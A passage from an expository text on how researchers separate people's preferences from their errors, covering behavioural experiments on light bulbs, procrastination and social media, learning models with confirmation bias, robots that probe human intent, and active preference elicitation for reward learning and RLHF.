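Participants may have chosen the fluorescent bulb because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. To test for this, Allcott and Taubinsky also told some of the treatment group about the bulb's drawbacks, its mercury content and slow warm-up. The amount these participants would pay rose by $2.14, about 35 cents less than the rise among those who read only about the savings. That difference could easily be due to chance. Participants also disagreed about what the study was for, which makes it less likely that they were all trying to please the experimenters in the same way.

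Some participants may not have absorbed the information. In a survey after the experiment, only about 30 percent of the treatment group gave a savings figure that matched the one on the screen. The information had a 34 percent larger effect on these participants than on the treatment group as a whole, so the $2.30 may understate the original error.

A second experiment, in the stores of a home improvement chain, raises the same problem. Online, the information had increased the fluorescent bulb's market share by 12 percentage points. In the stores, it had no statistically significant effect, and Allcott and Taubinsky put the upper limit of the effect at about 5 percentage points. Shoppers in the stores may have been better informed to begin with, and so made smaller mistakes. Or they may have paid little attention in a busy store, in which case the experiment didn't remove the mistakes it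 was meant to measure.

Some errors could survive even if people understood everything. People may undervalue savings that arrive a few cents at a time, even after the savings are added up for them. Allcott and Taubinsky suggest this as one explanation for why an unusually large share of informed participants, about 38 percent, valued the two options almost equally when the screen had just described savings of $40. Perhaps these participants expected to break or discard the efficient bulb early, which would be no mistake. But if the bulb was worth $7.66 more to them, as it was on average to the other informed participants, a ban on incandescent bulbs would bring a gain of $1.22 per package instead of a loss of 44 cents. So whether the ban is a good idea depends on whether these participants made an error that the experiment wasn't designed to remove.

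Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, think economists are generally too confident about such policies. They argue that economists can rarely learn from data on choices how preferences and errors are distributed across a population. Suppose two medical treatments each work for half of all patients. If they work for different halves, everyone recovers when patients choose perfectly, and nobody does when patients always choose the wrong one. A planner who knows both success rates therefore learns nothing from them about how well patients would do if they chose for themselves. Experiments like the one with light bulbs can supply some of the missing information because they measure each person's error, but only the error they remove.

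### Why timing doesn't reveal procrastination

*Present bias* means giving extra weight to what happens now compared with any later time. The employee who gave anything later only 70 percent of the weight she would give it today was present-biased. Leaving tasks until the last minute is not enough to show present bias, because there may be good reasons to wait.

Suppose an employee has two days to file each expenses claim, and the time it takes depends on how busy the office is. She files a quarter of her claims on the first day and the rest on the second. An analyst who doesn't know how long the claims take could explain this in two ways:

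| | Time a claim takes | Average | She files on the first day if it takes less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 10 minutes on a quarter of days, 30 on the rest | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Later costs get 60 percent weight | 10 minutes on a quarter of days, 14 on another quarter, 30 on the rest | 21 minutes | 12.6 minutes |

In both cases, she files on the first day only when it takes 10 minutes. In the first case she is right to wait. In the second, she sometimes puts off a 14-minute job that will take 21 minutes on average the next day.

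Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that the problem is general. They assume that the net benefit of doing the task is drawn independently each day from the same distribution. A person who hasn't yet done the task then becomes more likely to do it as the deadline approaches. But for any data with this pattern and any degree of present bias, some distribution of net benefits explains the data exactly, whether people fully foresee their own bias or don't foresee it at all. Recording when people finish tasks therefore can't show how present-biased they are, even with unlimited data.

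An experimenter can learn more by setting the dates and payoffs. In the laboratory experiment in *How Soon Is Now?*, participants made choices about earlier and later payments. When same-day payments came immediately after the session, participants gave later money an estimated 90 to 92 percent of the weight they gave to money now, so $100 at once was worth about $110 later. This present bias didn't appear without immediate payment. Several earlier studies had found little or no present bias for money, but many had briefly delayed the first payment to make both payments equally convenient, which may have removed the bias.

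### Social media use and self-control

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) combined several of these methods outside the laboratory. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. They spent an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Allcott and colleagues say someone has a self-control problem if they use these apps more than they would have chosen in advance. In the model, an hour of use seems worth γ dollars more at the time than it did beforehand, where γ measures temptation.

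The researchers let a random 60 percent of participants set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so someone would set Tuesday's Instagram limit on Monday, before feeling Tuesday's temptation. Access to the limits reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. Setting limits was optional, but 78 percent of the group still had limits below their usual use in the final weeks.

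This doesn't prove that participants foresaw a self-control problem. As Allcott and colleagues acknowledge, Carrera and colleagues show that people may also accept commitments to please an experimenter or because they choose carelessly. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept using the limits for 12 weeks, and that those who did tended to show other signs of wanting to use their phones less. They also used a method that Carrera and colleagues prefer, asking people how much they value an incentive to change their own behaviour.

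The incentive was $50 for each hour a person cut from their average daily use over 20 days, or $2.50 per hour given up. Suppose someone expects to cut an hour a day and earn $50. If she has no self-control problem, the least valuable minutes she gives up are worth almost nothing to her and the most valuable are worth almost $2.50 an hour. If her demand curve is a straight line, the average is $1.25 an hour, so she loses $25 of enjoyment over the 20 days and the bonus is worth $25 to her. If she values it at $40, the extra $15 for 20 hours implies she expects a temptation of 75 cents an hour. This assumes she predicts her own response correctly and has no other reason to like the bonus, such as enjoying a challenge.

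Her valuation reflects only the temptation she expects. To measure the rest, Allcott and colleagues asked participants to forecast their own use and paid them for accuracy. Participants with neither the limits nor the bonus used the apps about 6 minutes a day more than they had forecast, even though the survey had just reminded them of their recent use. If people forecast honestly and are wrong only about temptation, this gap measures the temptation they don't foresee.

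The bonus also lets us express these results in dollars. While it was available, it reduced use by 56 minutes a day. If 56 minutes corresponds to $2.50 an hour, the 22-minute effect of the limits corresponds to a γ of about $1 an hour, and the 6-minute forecasting error to about 27 cents. This conversion is rough because it ignores habits, which also affected use. People who had received the bonus still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than others in the three weeks after it ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

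Habits increase the effect of self-control problems on app use. Without temptation, people would use the apps less, which would weaken the habit and reduce their use further. In Allcott and colleagues' model, self-control problems cause 48 minutes of use a day in the long run, or 31 percent of the total. The calculation assumes that demand is linear, that habits fade at a constant rate and that limits remove all temptation. If limits remove only some of it, 31 percent is too low. But the surveys guided participants to set limits that matched their stated ideals, and some may have complied without much conviction, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate is also higher than the reduction people said they wanted. On average, participants would ideally have cut their Facebook use by 22 percent and their use of every other app by less.

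Participants also vary widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief about the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. They warn that the data are from 2020, before short videos became so popular.

### Choosing between Monday and Tuesday

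The social media experiment relies on a more controversial standard than the supermarket experiment. A shopper who overlooks the tax is wrong about how much she will pay. Someone who wants 30 minutes of Instagram on Monday and two hours on Tuesday needn't be wrong about any fact. Allcott and colleagues treat the choice made in advance as the standard, but the data fit equally well with the view that people are too strict with themselves when they plan. On that view, the limits made people use social media 22 minutes a day too little.

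Participants would give up an average of $4.20 for another three weeks of access to the limits, but this is not fully independent evidence for the advance choice, because they were again choosing in advance. Their later reports are more informative. People with access to the limits reported less compulsive phone use and were more likely to say that their phones improved their lives. However, the effects on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to detect.

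Similarly, when people spend more time on a platform after it adds a feature, they may be enjoying it more or finding it harder to stop. Allcott and colleagues propose calling a feature addictive if people use it but would prefer in advance not to have it. By this test, the party host from *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* could decide whether to refill the bowl by asking the guests before they arrive. The distinction also has legal consequences. In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles decided that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently.

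People who plan ahead also lack information. Someone who sets a 30-minute limit on Monday doesn't know that a friend will go into hospital on Tuesday and want to exchange messages all evening. Allcott and colleagues therefore randomly varied what happened when participants reached a limit. Some could extend it at once, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. A person who has just waited knows about the friend and, if temptation fades within a few minutes, no longer feels much of it, so their choice may be a better standard than Monday's plan or Tuesday's impulse. The brief describes the analysis of these delays as ongoing work.

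Some errors may have no suitable standard. Goldin and Reck point out that when people's choices depend on a default or on the order of the options, an analyst often has little reason to believe that everyone chooses well under any of the observed conditions.

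## Controlling outcomes and probing reactions

To remove an error, an experimenter has to know which error to look for and what people would choose without it. The experimenter can instead leave a person's judgement alone, control what happens after each choice, and watch how they react. Someone who keeps returning to an option after it has failed many times in a row may be overlooking the failures.

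In October 2026, Biechy and colleagues analysed a model of this kind of experiment. Suppose the office worker wants to stay alert in the afternoon, and every day she gets a coffee from one of several machines. The machines sometimes dispense decaf by mistake, so each one keeps her alert on only a certain share of days. She has to learn these shares by trying the machines. An observer sees which machine she uses each day, but not whether the coffee worked.

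The model assumes that she learns sensibly, except that she sometimes misjudges whether a cup worked. For each machine, she keeps a tally of the cups that seemed to work and those that didn't. Each day she draws a plausible success rate for every machine from her beliefs and uses the machine with the highest draw. This rule, called *Thompson sampling*, makes her use the machine she thinks is best most of the time and try the others when she is unsure about them.

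### The same choices in a different office

In the simplest version of the model, which Biechy and colleagues call static bias, she misjudges cups with fixed probabilities. Let u be the probability that she records a success when the coffee worked, and v the probability that she records one when it didn't. If a machine works with probability μ, she records a success with probability

ν = u · μ + v · (1 − μ)

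Suppose she recognises every success but mistakes 30 percent of failures for successes, so u = 1 and v = 0.3. A machine that works on 50 percent of days then seems to her to work on 65 percent (0.5 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.65). One that works on 20 percent of days seems to work on 44 percent.

Suppose a second worker judges every cup correctly, in an office where the two machines actually work on 65 and 44 percent of days. If both workers start with the same beliefs, they have the same probability of choosing the first machine on the first day. If they choose it, each has a 65 percent chance of recording a success. Workers with the same record have the same beliefs, so their probabilities of choosing each machine also match on the second day, and so on for any number of days. An observer who starts out thinking the first worker has a 50 percent chance of being biased will still think so after ten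 years.

In simulations with histories of up to 800 choices, two machine learning classifiers and an estimate of the best possible statistical rule all identified biased users about 50 percent of the time. The proof implies this result, so the simulations are mainly a check on the code. The result depends on the observer not knowing how well the machines work. In the same simulations, an observer who could also see the payoffs learned which users were biased.

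This particular bias does the worker little harm. As long as u is larger than v, the better machine still seems better to her. She learns more slowly, because a difference of 30 percentage points looks like 21, but she eventually settles on the better machine. If v is larger than u, she settles on the worse one. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, a case that Biechy and colleagues simulated, the machine that works on 50 percent of days seems to work on 55 percent, and the one that works on 20 percent seems to work on 70. Her choices then look exactly like those of someone for whom the worse machine is the better one, much as in the sign-flipped decomposition.

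### What watching a learner can reveal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also study an observer who sees only a learner's choices, but their learners make mistakes that fade with experience. For example, a film viewer might try several genres before settling on thrillers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who copies the viewer's latest choice loses at most one unit more in total than the viewer does while learning.

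This guarantee also covers the worker who misreads 30 percent of failures, because her average regret still falls to zero. An observer can therefore learn which machine is best for her without learning that she is biased. The guarantee doesn't cover the worker who settles on the worse machine, because her regret keeps growing, but an observer can't tell her apart from a covered worker by her choices alone.

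To learn how much better the favourite machine is, the observer needs a stronger assumption, such as that the learner's choices become Boltzmann-rational over time. If such a learner's estimates improve fast enough, their early mistakes hardly matter, and most of the bound on the observer's error comes from having seen a limited number of choices.

### Withholding the payoff

*Confirmation bias* means discounting evidence against what one already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model of it, the worker always recognises a success, but how often she notices a failure depends on how much she trusts the machine. If she expects it to work with probability m, she notices a failure with probability of at most

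C · (1 − m)^p

where C is positive and p is greater than 1. With C = 1 and p = 2, someone who expects a machine to work half of the time notices at most 25 percent of its failures. Someone who expects it to work on 90 percent of days notices at most 1 percent.

Each time she mistakes a failure for a success, she trusts the machine more and becomes even less likely to notice the next failure. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user has a nonzero chance of getting stuck on an inferior option forever, provided that she isn't too optimistic about the alternatives at the start. In one simulation, four options succeeded 50, 80, 60 and 30 percent of the time, and users initially expected the first to succeed 67 percent of the time and each of the others 25 percent. After 1,000 rounds, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users were stuck on the first option. On average, biased users had lost 17 times as much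 as unbiased ones by not choosing the best option.

To expose this bias, the experimenter fills one machine with decaf and makes the worker use it for a fixed number of days. Suppose she starts out as if she had seen five of its cups work and one fail, so she expects it to work on 83 percent of days. After 16 decaf cups, an unbiased worker's tally is five successes and 17 failures, so she expects it to work on 23 percent of days. A worker who mistook all 16 failures for successes has a tally of 21 successes and one failure, so she expects 95 percent. The experimenter then lets the worker choose freely and concludes that she is biased if she goes back to the same machine.

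The invariance assumption here is that the decaf changes only the outcomes. The worker must still want to be alert, and must learn and misjudge cups as before. Biechy and colleagues prove that if she already trusts the machine enough, a long enough run of failures makes the chance of a wrong conclusion as small as the experimenter likes. Their formula guarantees that 260 failures are enough for 95 percent accuracy in this example, though 16 were enough in simulations.

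A gentler test lets the worker choose freely and withholds the payoff only when she picks the machine in question. An unbiased worker soon stops choosing it, but a biased one continues. This test takes 27 rounds instead of 16, but unbiased workers experience an average of only 9.6 failures instead of 16.1.

The users in this simulation were extremely biased. They had less than a 1 in 500 chance of ever noticing a failure, however many they suffered. Biechy and colleagues also tested milder biases:

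| Failures the user notices at first | Rounds needed when forced | Rounds needed when unforced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,600 | 16 | 27 |
| 1 in 12 | 18 | 34 |
| 1 in 9 | 24 | Not reached within 600 |

The unforced test breaks down suddenly because noticing one failure makes the next easier to notice. If a user who starts out noticing one failure in nine catches the very first one, her chance of noticing the next rises to about one in three. Her trust can then collapse, and she leaves the machine much as an unbiased user would.

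The observer also has to know how strong the user's beliefs are at the start. Suppose an unbiased worker has used the machine for years and seen 500 of 600 cups work. She too expects it to work on 83 percent of days, but after 16 failures she still expects 81 percent, and she has good reason to go back to it. An observer who assumed that she had seen only six cups would mistake the effect of her experience for bias. Biechy and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by giving both kinds of user the same starting beliefs, which the observer knows.

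### Tests with a language model

Biechy and colleagues also used Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to identify which users had the static bias from their choice histories. Its accuracy was between 49 and 51 percent. They then tested it on users with confirmation bias and included a record of which payoffs the experimenter had withheld. Its accuracy rose to 68 percent with forced choices and 55 percent with unforced ones. Its confidence scores were more useful than its classifications. When one biased and one unbiased user from the forced test were compared, the biased user had the higher score up to 92 percent of the time. So the histories contained evidence of the bias, but the model used a poor cutoff for classifying users as biased.

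In another test, the model played the user. Biechy and colleagues described an option's track record, told the model that the option had just failed, and asked it to report the outcome. It reported up to 35 percent of failures as successes, most often when the track record led it to expect success 83 percent of the time. It reported every real success correctly. This looks like mild confirmation bias. The model still reported about two-thirds of failures correctly, whereas the unforced test had failed on simulated users who began by noticing one in nine failures.

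### Two biases and two proofs

The abstract of Biechy and colleagues' paper presents intervention as the remedy for what observation cannot do. Their proofs support less than this, because they concern different biases:

| Bias | Watching choices | Withholding payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Static, never takes a failure for a success (v = 0) | Cannot reveal the bias | Cannot reveal it either |
| Static, sometimes takes a failure for a success (v > 0) | Cannot reveal the bias | Breaks the exact match, but nobody has shown by how much |
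| Confirmation bias | Unknown | Reveals the bias if the user is confident enough |

The paper does not show that any single bias both requires an intervention to detect and can be detected with one. Perhaps an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching for long enough. Biechy and colleagues call this an open problem.

In the coffee example, the first row describes a worker who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure. She will record each decaf cup correctly, and so will her unbiased counterpart in the other office, so the experiment gives them identical experiences. In the second row, the worker who misreads 30 percent of failures will record about five successes from 16 decaf cups, and her counterpart will record none. That difference could be enough to tell them apart. But if another machine seems to work on 44 percent of days, both will eventually leave the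 decaf machine, and the observer will have to judge from how quickly they leave.

Even a successful test shows only that the worker has a bias, not which machine is best for her. While the experimenter controls the outcomes, the worker's choices provide no new information about how well the machine normally works. Her earlier choices may not help much either, because if she got stuck on one machine early, she has hardly tried the others.

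The model also takes for granted what she values. If she cares about feeling alert rather than being alert, a cup of decaf that she mistakes for real coffee gives her what she wants. In that case her tally contains no errors, and she is right to go back to the machine. Her reaction to the decaf doesn't settle whether to call her biased, because that is a normative question.

Biechy and colleagues don't recommend using their test on people as it stands. They expect that 16 failures in a row would frustrate users, damage their trust or drive them away, and they say nobody should fabricate outcomes for real users. A user who quits because they are annoyed would also look unbiased.

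### Robots that provoke a reaction

An experimenter can sometimes learn from a single reaction, if different kinds of people would react differently. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, applied this idea to self-driving cars. Their car had to estimate whether the driver of another car was paying attention. Attentive and distracted drivers behave much the same on an open road, so the car edged into the other driver's lane, braked lightly in front of them or inched into an intersection. Attentive drivers tend to slow down or move away, while distracted ones tend to carry on.

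Sadigh and colleagues gave the car a reward function for each type of driver and had it plan these manoeuvres itself, rather than programming them by hand. For every manoeuvre available, the car predicts how each type would respond and how much the response would reduce its uncertainty about the driver. It then picks a manoeuvre that balances this information against safe progress, observes the response, updates its probabilities and plans again.

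In a driving simulator, eight people drove while paying attention and while playing a game on a phone. In each condition, they drove with a car that probed them and with one that only watched. The probing car assigned attentive drivers a higher probability of being attentive than the passive car did, and distracted drivers a lower one. It also backed off when a driver seemed distracted. The study was small, and the car only had to distinguish between two types of driver, but the probing car did better in all three situations.

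To model a distracted driver, Sadigh and colleagues took the reward function of an ordinary driver and reduced the weight on avoiding collisions. This may predict the driver's reactions well enough, but it describes an error as a value, since someone looking at a phone doesn't care less about crashing. A reckless driver who sees the other car and doesn't care would fit the same reward function, so the probe can't distinguish recklessness from distraction. That distinction is necessary for learning what the driver values, though not for a car that only has to avoid a crash.

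Later work has applied the same approach to crowds. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, had a robot move among tens of simulated people and estimate each one's personality from how they walked around it. Provoking reactions reduced the average error by 29.2 percent and the robot's uncertainty by 79.9 percent compared with passive watching. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the robot's confidence may have grown faster than its accuracy. Ji and colleagues also had to make the robot less aggressive to keep people comfortable, and they describe a trade-off between people's comfort and the information the robot gathers.

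### Leading people to a revealing choice

A robot can also arrange for a person to face a choice that shows what they are trying to do. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call such a situation a *critical decision point*. The robot starts with a list of possible goals and, for each goal, a set of ways in which a person might pursue it. For any situation s, it calculates

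M(s) = Σ D(π_i(· | s), π_j(· | s))

where π_i(· | s) gives the probabilities of the person's next action if they have goal i, D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the sum runs over all pairs of goals. If M is above a chosen threshold, the person's next action will say a lot about their goal.

In their cooking task, a person and a robot take turns working on one of 30 dishes, and only the person knows which. The robot does the steps that the remaining possible dishes share, so the person has to do the steps that reveal the dish. For example, if the robot has narrowed the options to oatmeal and a parfait, it fetches a spoon, which is useful for both, and leaves the person to fetch either salt for the oatmeal or sugar for the parfait.

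The average dish took 18.7 steps in simulation. Ghose and colleagues compared how many unnecessary steps different robots caused:

| How the robot chose its actions | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Generic steps that lead to a critical decision point | 0.70 |
| Maximum information, as with Sadigh and colleagues' car | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring earlier steps | 9.46 |
| Helping with the most likely dish | 11.0 |

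The robot that sought maximum information often did something that suited only a few dishes. In a test with a real robot, it fetched an onion while the person was making a smoothie. The robot that helped with the most likely dish tended to guess wrong early and then build on its mistake.

The same method worked when the person wanted to keep the goal secret. In a game of hide-and-seek, the robot knew several routes the hider might follow, but not which one the hider had chosen. It showed itself so that the hider dodged towards a place where the routes diverge, then moved out of sight. The hider, thinking the danger had passed, returned to the original route, and the next turn showed which route it was. With real robots, this method caught the hider in an average of 27 time steps. Searching at random took 39 steps longer, and chasing the hider took 24 steps longer, because a hider who keeps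 dodging reveals little about where they were going.

These results come from people who behaved as the robot expected. The simulated cooks and hiders followed plans from the robot's own list, and in the real tests one of the researchers played the human. Ghose and colleagues assume that people act rationally, make no mistakes and don't change their goal, so the robot doesn't have to separate a person's errors from their values. If someone making a parfait picks up the salt by accident, the robot will conclude that they want oatmeal. Such a slip does the most damage at a critical decision point, because the robot draws its strongest conclusion from a single action there.

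People may also react differently once they know what the robot is doing. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) compares this to a gymnastics coach exaggerating and simplifying moves that they would perform differently in competition. A person who wants a robot to understand them may do the same, and the robot will misread these demonstrations if it treats them as ordinary behaviour. A hider who knows about critical decision points has the opposite incentive and could take a wrong turn on purpose.

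The probe may also change the person it is meant to measure. Sadigh and colleagues assume that a driver's style stays the same during the encounter, but they acknowledge that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when another car starts nudging into their lane. That car would then correctly identify the driver as aggressive, but its own nudging would have caused the aggression.

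## Asking questions chosen to be informative

Often the easiest way to find out what people want is to ask them. Their answers are still behaviour produced by a planner, but the questioner can choose which options to offer. Engineers call this *active preference elicitation*. The intervention changes the question, and the invariance assumption is that a person's values, and the way those values produce answers, stay the same across questions.

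The algorithm starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have. It picks the question with the highest expected *information gain*, records the answer, updates the probabilities and repeats. The update is Bayes' rule:

P(R | answer) ∝ P(answer | R) · P(R)

Here P(answer | R) comes from an assumed model of how people answer, usually the Boltzmann formula. The information gain of a question is

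gain = H(answer) − Σ_R P(R) · H(answer | R)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and an answer that is certain in advance has 0. The first term is the questioner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the questioner knew the person's values, because people don't always answer the same way. A good question is therefore one whose answer the questioner can't predict but the person can give easily.

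Suppose the canteen manager thinks the office worker is equally likely to care mainly about taste or mainly about staying alert. The manager can offer her a delicious decaf or a bitter strong coffee. She picks the decaf with probability 0.9 if she cares mainly about taste and 0.1 if she cares mainly about staying alert. The manager therefore thinks she is equally likely to pick either coffee, so the first term is 1 bit. The second term is the entropy of a 90–10 split, which is 0.47 bits, so the question yields 0.53 bits. If the manager instead offers two similar coffees, and she picks the first with probability 0.6 if she cares mainly about taste and 0.4 if she cares mainly about staying alert, the second term is 0.97 bits and the question yields only 0.03 bits.

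The interview is much shorter with questions of the first kind. Two decaf answers in a row make the manager 99 percent sure that she cares about taste, and it takes 2.4 questions on average to become this sure either way. With questions of the second kind, the manager needs to hear one answer 11 more times than the other to be as sure, which takes about 54 questions on average.

The best question also changes as the manager learns. After one decaf answer, the probability that she cares about taste is 0.9, and another question of the first kind would yield only 0.21 bits of information. A question about something else may now be more useful.

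### From comparisons to interviews

Early work applied this idea to robots and cars, whose movements are hard for people to demonstrate or score with a number. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked people which of two possible movements they preferred. Their algorithm designed each pair so that the answer would eliminate the largest volume of remaining reward functions. In a driving simulation, it found the right reward function faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or could only pick from existing ones.

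Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this criterion. When there are two options, it gives the highest possible score to any question whose answers seem equally likely overall. Both of the manager's questions would get this score, and so would a choice between two identical cups of coffee. The method had worked in practice only because the search for the best question tended to get stuck on one that scored slightly lower but was much more useful.

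Even when the options differ, the criterion can lead to questions that are too hard to answer. A robot learning how fast to reach for a plate might ask whether someone prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Information gain avoids such questions because its second term penalises those that people can't answer reliably. Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria with 15 people in simulations and 12 people using a real robot. People found the information-gain questions easier, and in the simulations they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them. The method can also stop by itself, once no remaining question is informative enough to justify the person's time.

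These methods ask only for choices between prepared options. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) instead had GPT-4 interview people in ordinary language for five minutes about which articles they like, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Depending on the condition, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up cases for people to judge. The researchers told it to ask informative questions, but it didn't calculate information gain. Across 388 participants, who used either these interviews or older methods, the interviews often revealed more about people's preferences than instructions they wrote themselves, and raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

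Li and colleagues measured success by how well GPT-4 could then predict each person's judgements of new cases. This is a reasonable test for a system that has to judge email addresses as its user would. But if someone makes the same mistake in the interview and in the new cases, an interviewer that learns the mistake will score better than one that corrects for it.

### A question no answer can settle

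Suppose the worker chooses between fruit and cake according to the Boltzmann formula:

P(fruit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (R(fruit) − R(cake))))

If she values fruit 2.2 more than cake and β = 1, she chooses fruit with probability 0.9. If she values cake 2.2 more than fruit and β = −1, so that she tends to choose what she values less, she also chooses fruit with probability 0.9. Only the product of β and the difference in reward affects her answer, and flipping both signs leaves it unchanged.

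If a manager considers these two explanations equally likely, the question gives no information about which is true. The entropy of the answer is 0.47 bits before the manager knows which explanation is true, and it would still be 0.47 bits afterwards. No other question would help either, because for any pair of options, the two explanations assign the same probability to each answer. By Bayes' rule, the manager's probabilities stay at one half however many questions the worker answers. This is the sign-flipped decomposition from earlier, and for the same reason, questioning can't rule out the degenerate decompositions.

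Asking "Do you really want the fruit?" doesn't solve the problem, because her reply is also a choice. If she picks the reply she values less, and she values telling the truth, she will say the opposite of what she wants. The manager could assume that she answers at least one kind of question sensibly, and use those answers to determine the sign for the rest. This is a normative assumption, much like assuming that people choose well in some known condition.

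Bıyık and colleagues mention that a robot can learn β along with the reward function. But this can reveal the direction of someone's preferences only if β is assumed to be positive, and that assumption rules out in advance that the nightly app user is acting against their own values.

### Becoming confident in the wrong answer

If the assumed model of how people answer is wrong, asking more questions can make matters worse. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how this might happen. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on a reward function learned from people's comparisons. In the experiment's game, a delivery van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for collecting a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People see two short sections of a route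 and say which they prefer.

Most RLHF methods assume that people compare *partial return*, the total points scored within each section. Suppose that in one section the van collects a coin while driving away from its destination, and in the other it collects nothing but gets closer. The first scores −2 and the second −3. Many people would still prefer the second, because it puts the van in a better position.

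Suppose a learner knows the penalty for each move and considers a coin equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. If it assumes partial return with β = 1, it expects people to choose the coin section with probability 0.73 if coins are good and 0.27 if they are bad. If people prefer the other section in nine out of ten such comparisons, the learner will conclude, at odds of about 3,000 to 1, that coins are bad. It will then have little reason to ask about coins again, because it expects to learn almost nothing more.

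The assumption fits people's real answers poorly. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simply asked "Which path do you prefer?", partial return correctly predicted about 54 percent of choices, hardly better than guessing. A model based on *regret*, the number of points a section gives up compared with the best possible decisions, predicted about 69 percent. Regret takes into account where the van ends up. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person. A learner can consider several models at once, but if all are wrong, it may still assign high probability to the least bad one.

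### Inattention that looks like indifference

A common error in these models is to assume that people attend equally to everything they care about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone guiding a robot arm to show it how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't infer from this whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it.

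In their model, each feature i of the task has its own weight in the reward function, θ_i, and level of attention, β_i. The demonstrations depend only on the product β_i · θ_i. This product is 0.1 if the laptop matters a lot (θ_i = 2) but the person hardly attends to it (β_i = 0.05), and also if the laptop hardly matters (θ_i = 0.1) but the person attends to it fully (β_i = 1).

Questions can help here by directing the person's attention. The robot looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them, says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. If this explanation raises β_i to 1 in both cases, the product becomes 2 in the first and stays at 0.1 in the second. Merker and colleagues call the explanation a causal intervention. The invariance assumption is that the explanation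 changes the person's attention without changing how much they care. Merker and colleagues also assume that β_i is never negative, which rules out a sign flip on a single feature.

In a test with 12 people and a real robot arm, the learned reward function improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 after an explanation. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without saying why, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed people what it had learned so far. The differences between the explanation and the other two conditions were statistically significant.

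However, the robot had analysed the data differently in the explanation condition, giving more weight in the new demonstrations to the feature people had just been thinking about. When Merker and colleagues used the same weighting in every condition, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, the explanation condition also made the reward function worse, by 0.017. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from knowing what people were attending to rather than from better demonstrations.

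The study also couldn't show whether an explanation separates inattention from indifference, because the researchers had told all participants to keep the cup away from the laptop. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop might start avoiding it once a robot asks, because they take the question as a hint that they should. The robot would then record a preference that its question had created. In the simulations, a language model first removed features that a typical person wouldn't consider important. This avoids pointless questions, but it sometimes decides whether a person is indifferent by guessing what most people value. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether a feature matters at all.

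### Asking for the reason

People can also say why they chose an option. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue. The person always prefers the large box, but the robot may learn to prefer red boxes.

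Their method asks for a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space of numbers the robot uses to represent what it sees. The method then splits the representation of each option into a part along this direction and a part unrelated to it, and trains the reward function to explain the choice using only the first part.

Hwang and colleagues trained simulated robots on two tasks, picking up the larger cube, which was always red, and placing the larger cube, which was always blue. They then swapped the colours. The learned reward function was correct in 60 percent of the picking comparisons without reasons and 82 percent with them. Another method that used the reasons, but without requiring the reasons to explain the choice, reached only 62 percent. The gains were smaller with four tasks, and on one of those the new method did slightly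 worse than using no reasons.

A computer generated all the choices and reasons in these tests, so the reasons were always true. A real person might say they chose a box for its size when they were drawn to its colour, and the method would then remove colour, the real cause of the choice, from the reward function. If the person regards the pull of the colour as a mistake, removing it could bring the robot closer to what they value, but would also make the robot worse at predicting what they will choose.

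The robot could show people a large blue box next to a small red one instead of relying on their stated reasons. A single choice between the two would be good evidence of whether size or colour matters more to them. This requires control over the options, which people who collect preference data often give up.

### What random assignment adds

Companies often collect preferences by showing chatbot users two responses to their own request and recording which one they pick. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse this as a causal problem. The request and the two responses are the treatment, and the user's choice is the outcome. The aim is to predict what people would choose if someone showed them a different request and different responses.

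They list three assumptions that together are enough for recorded choices to answer this question:

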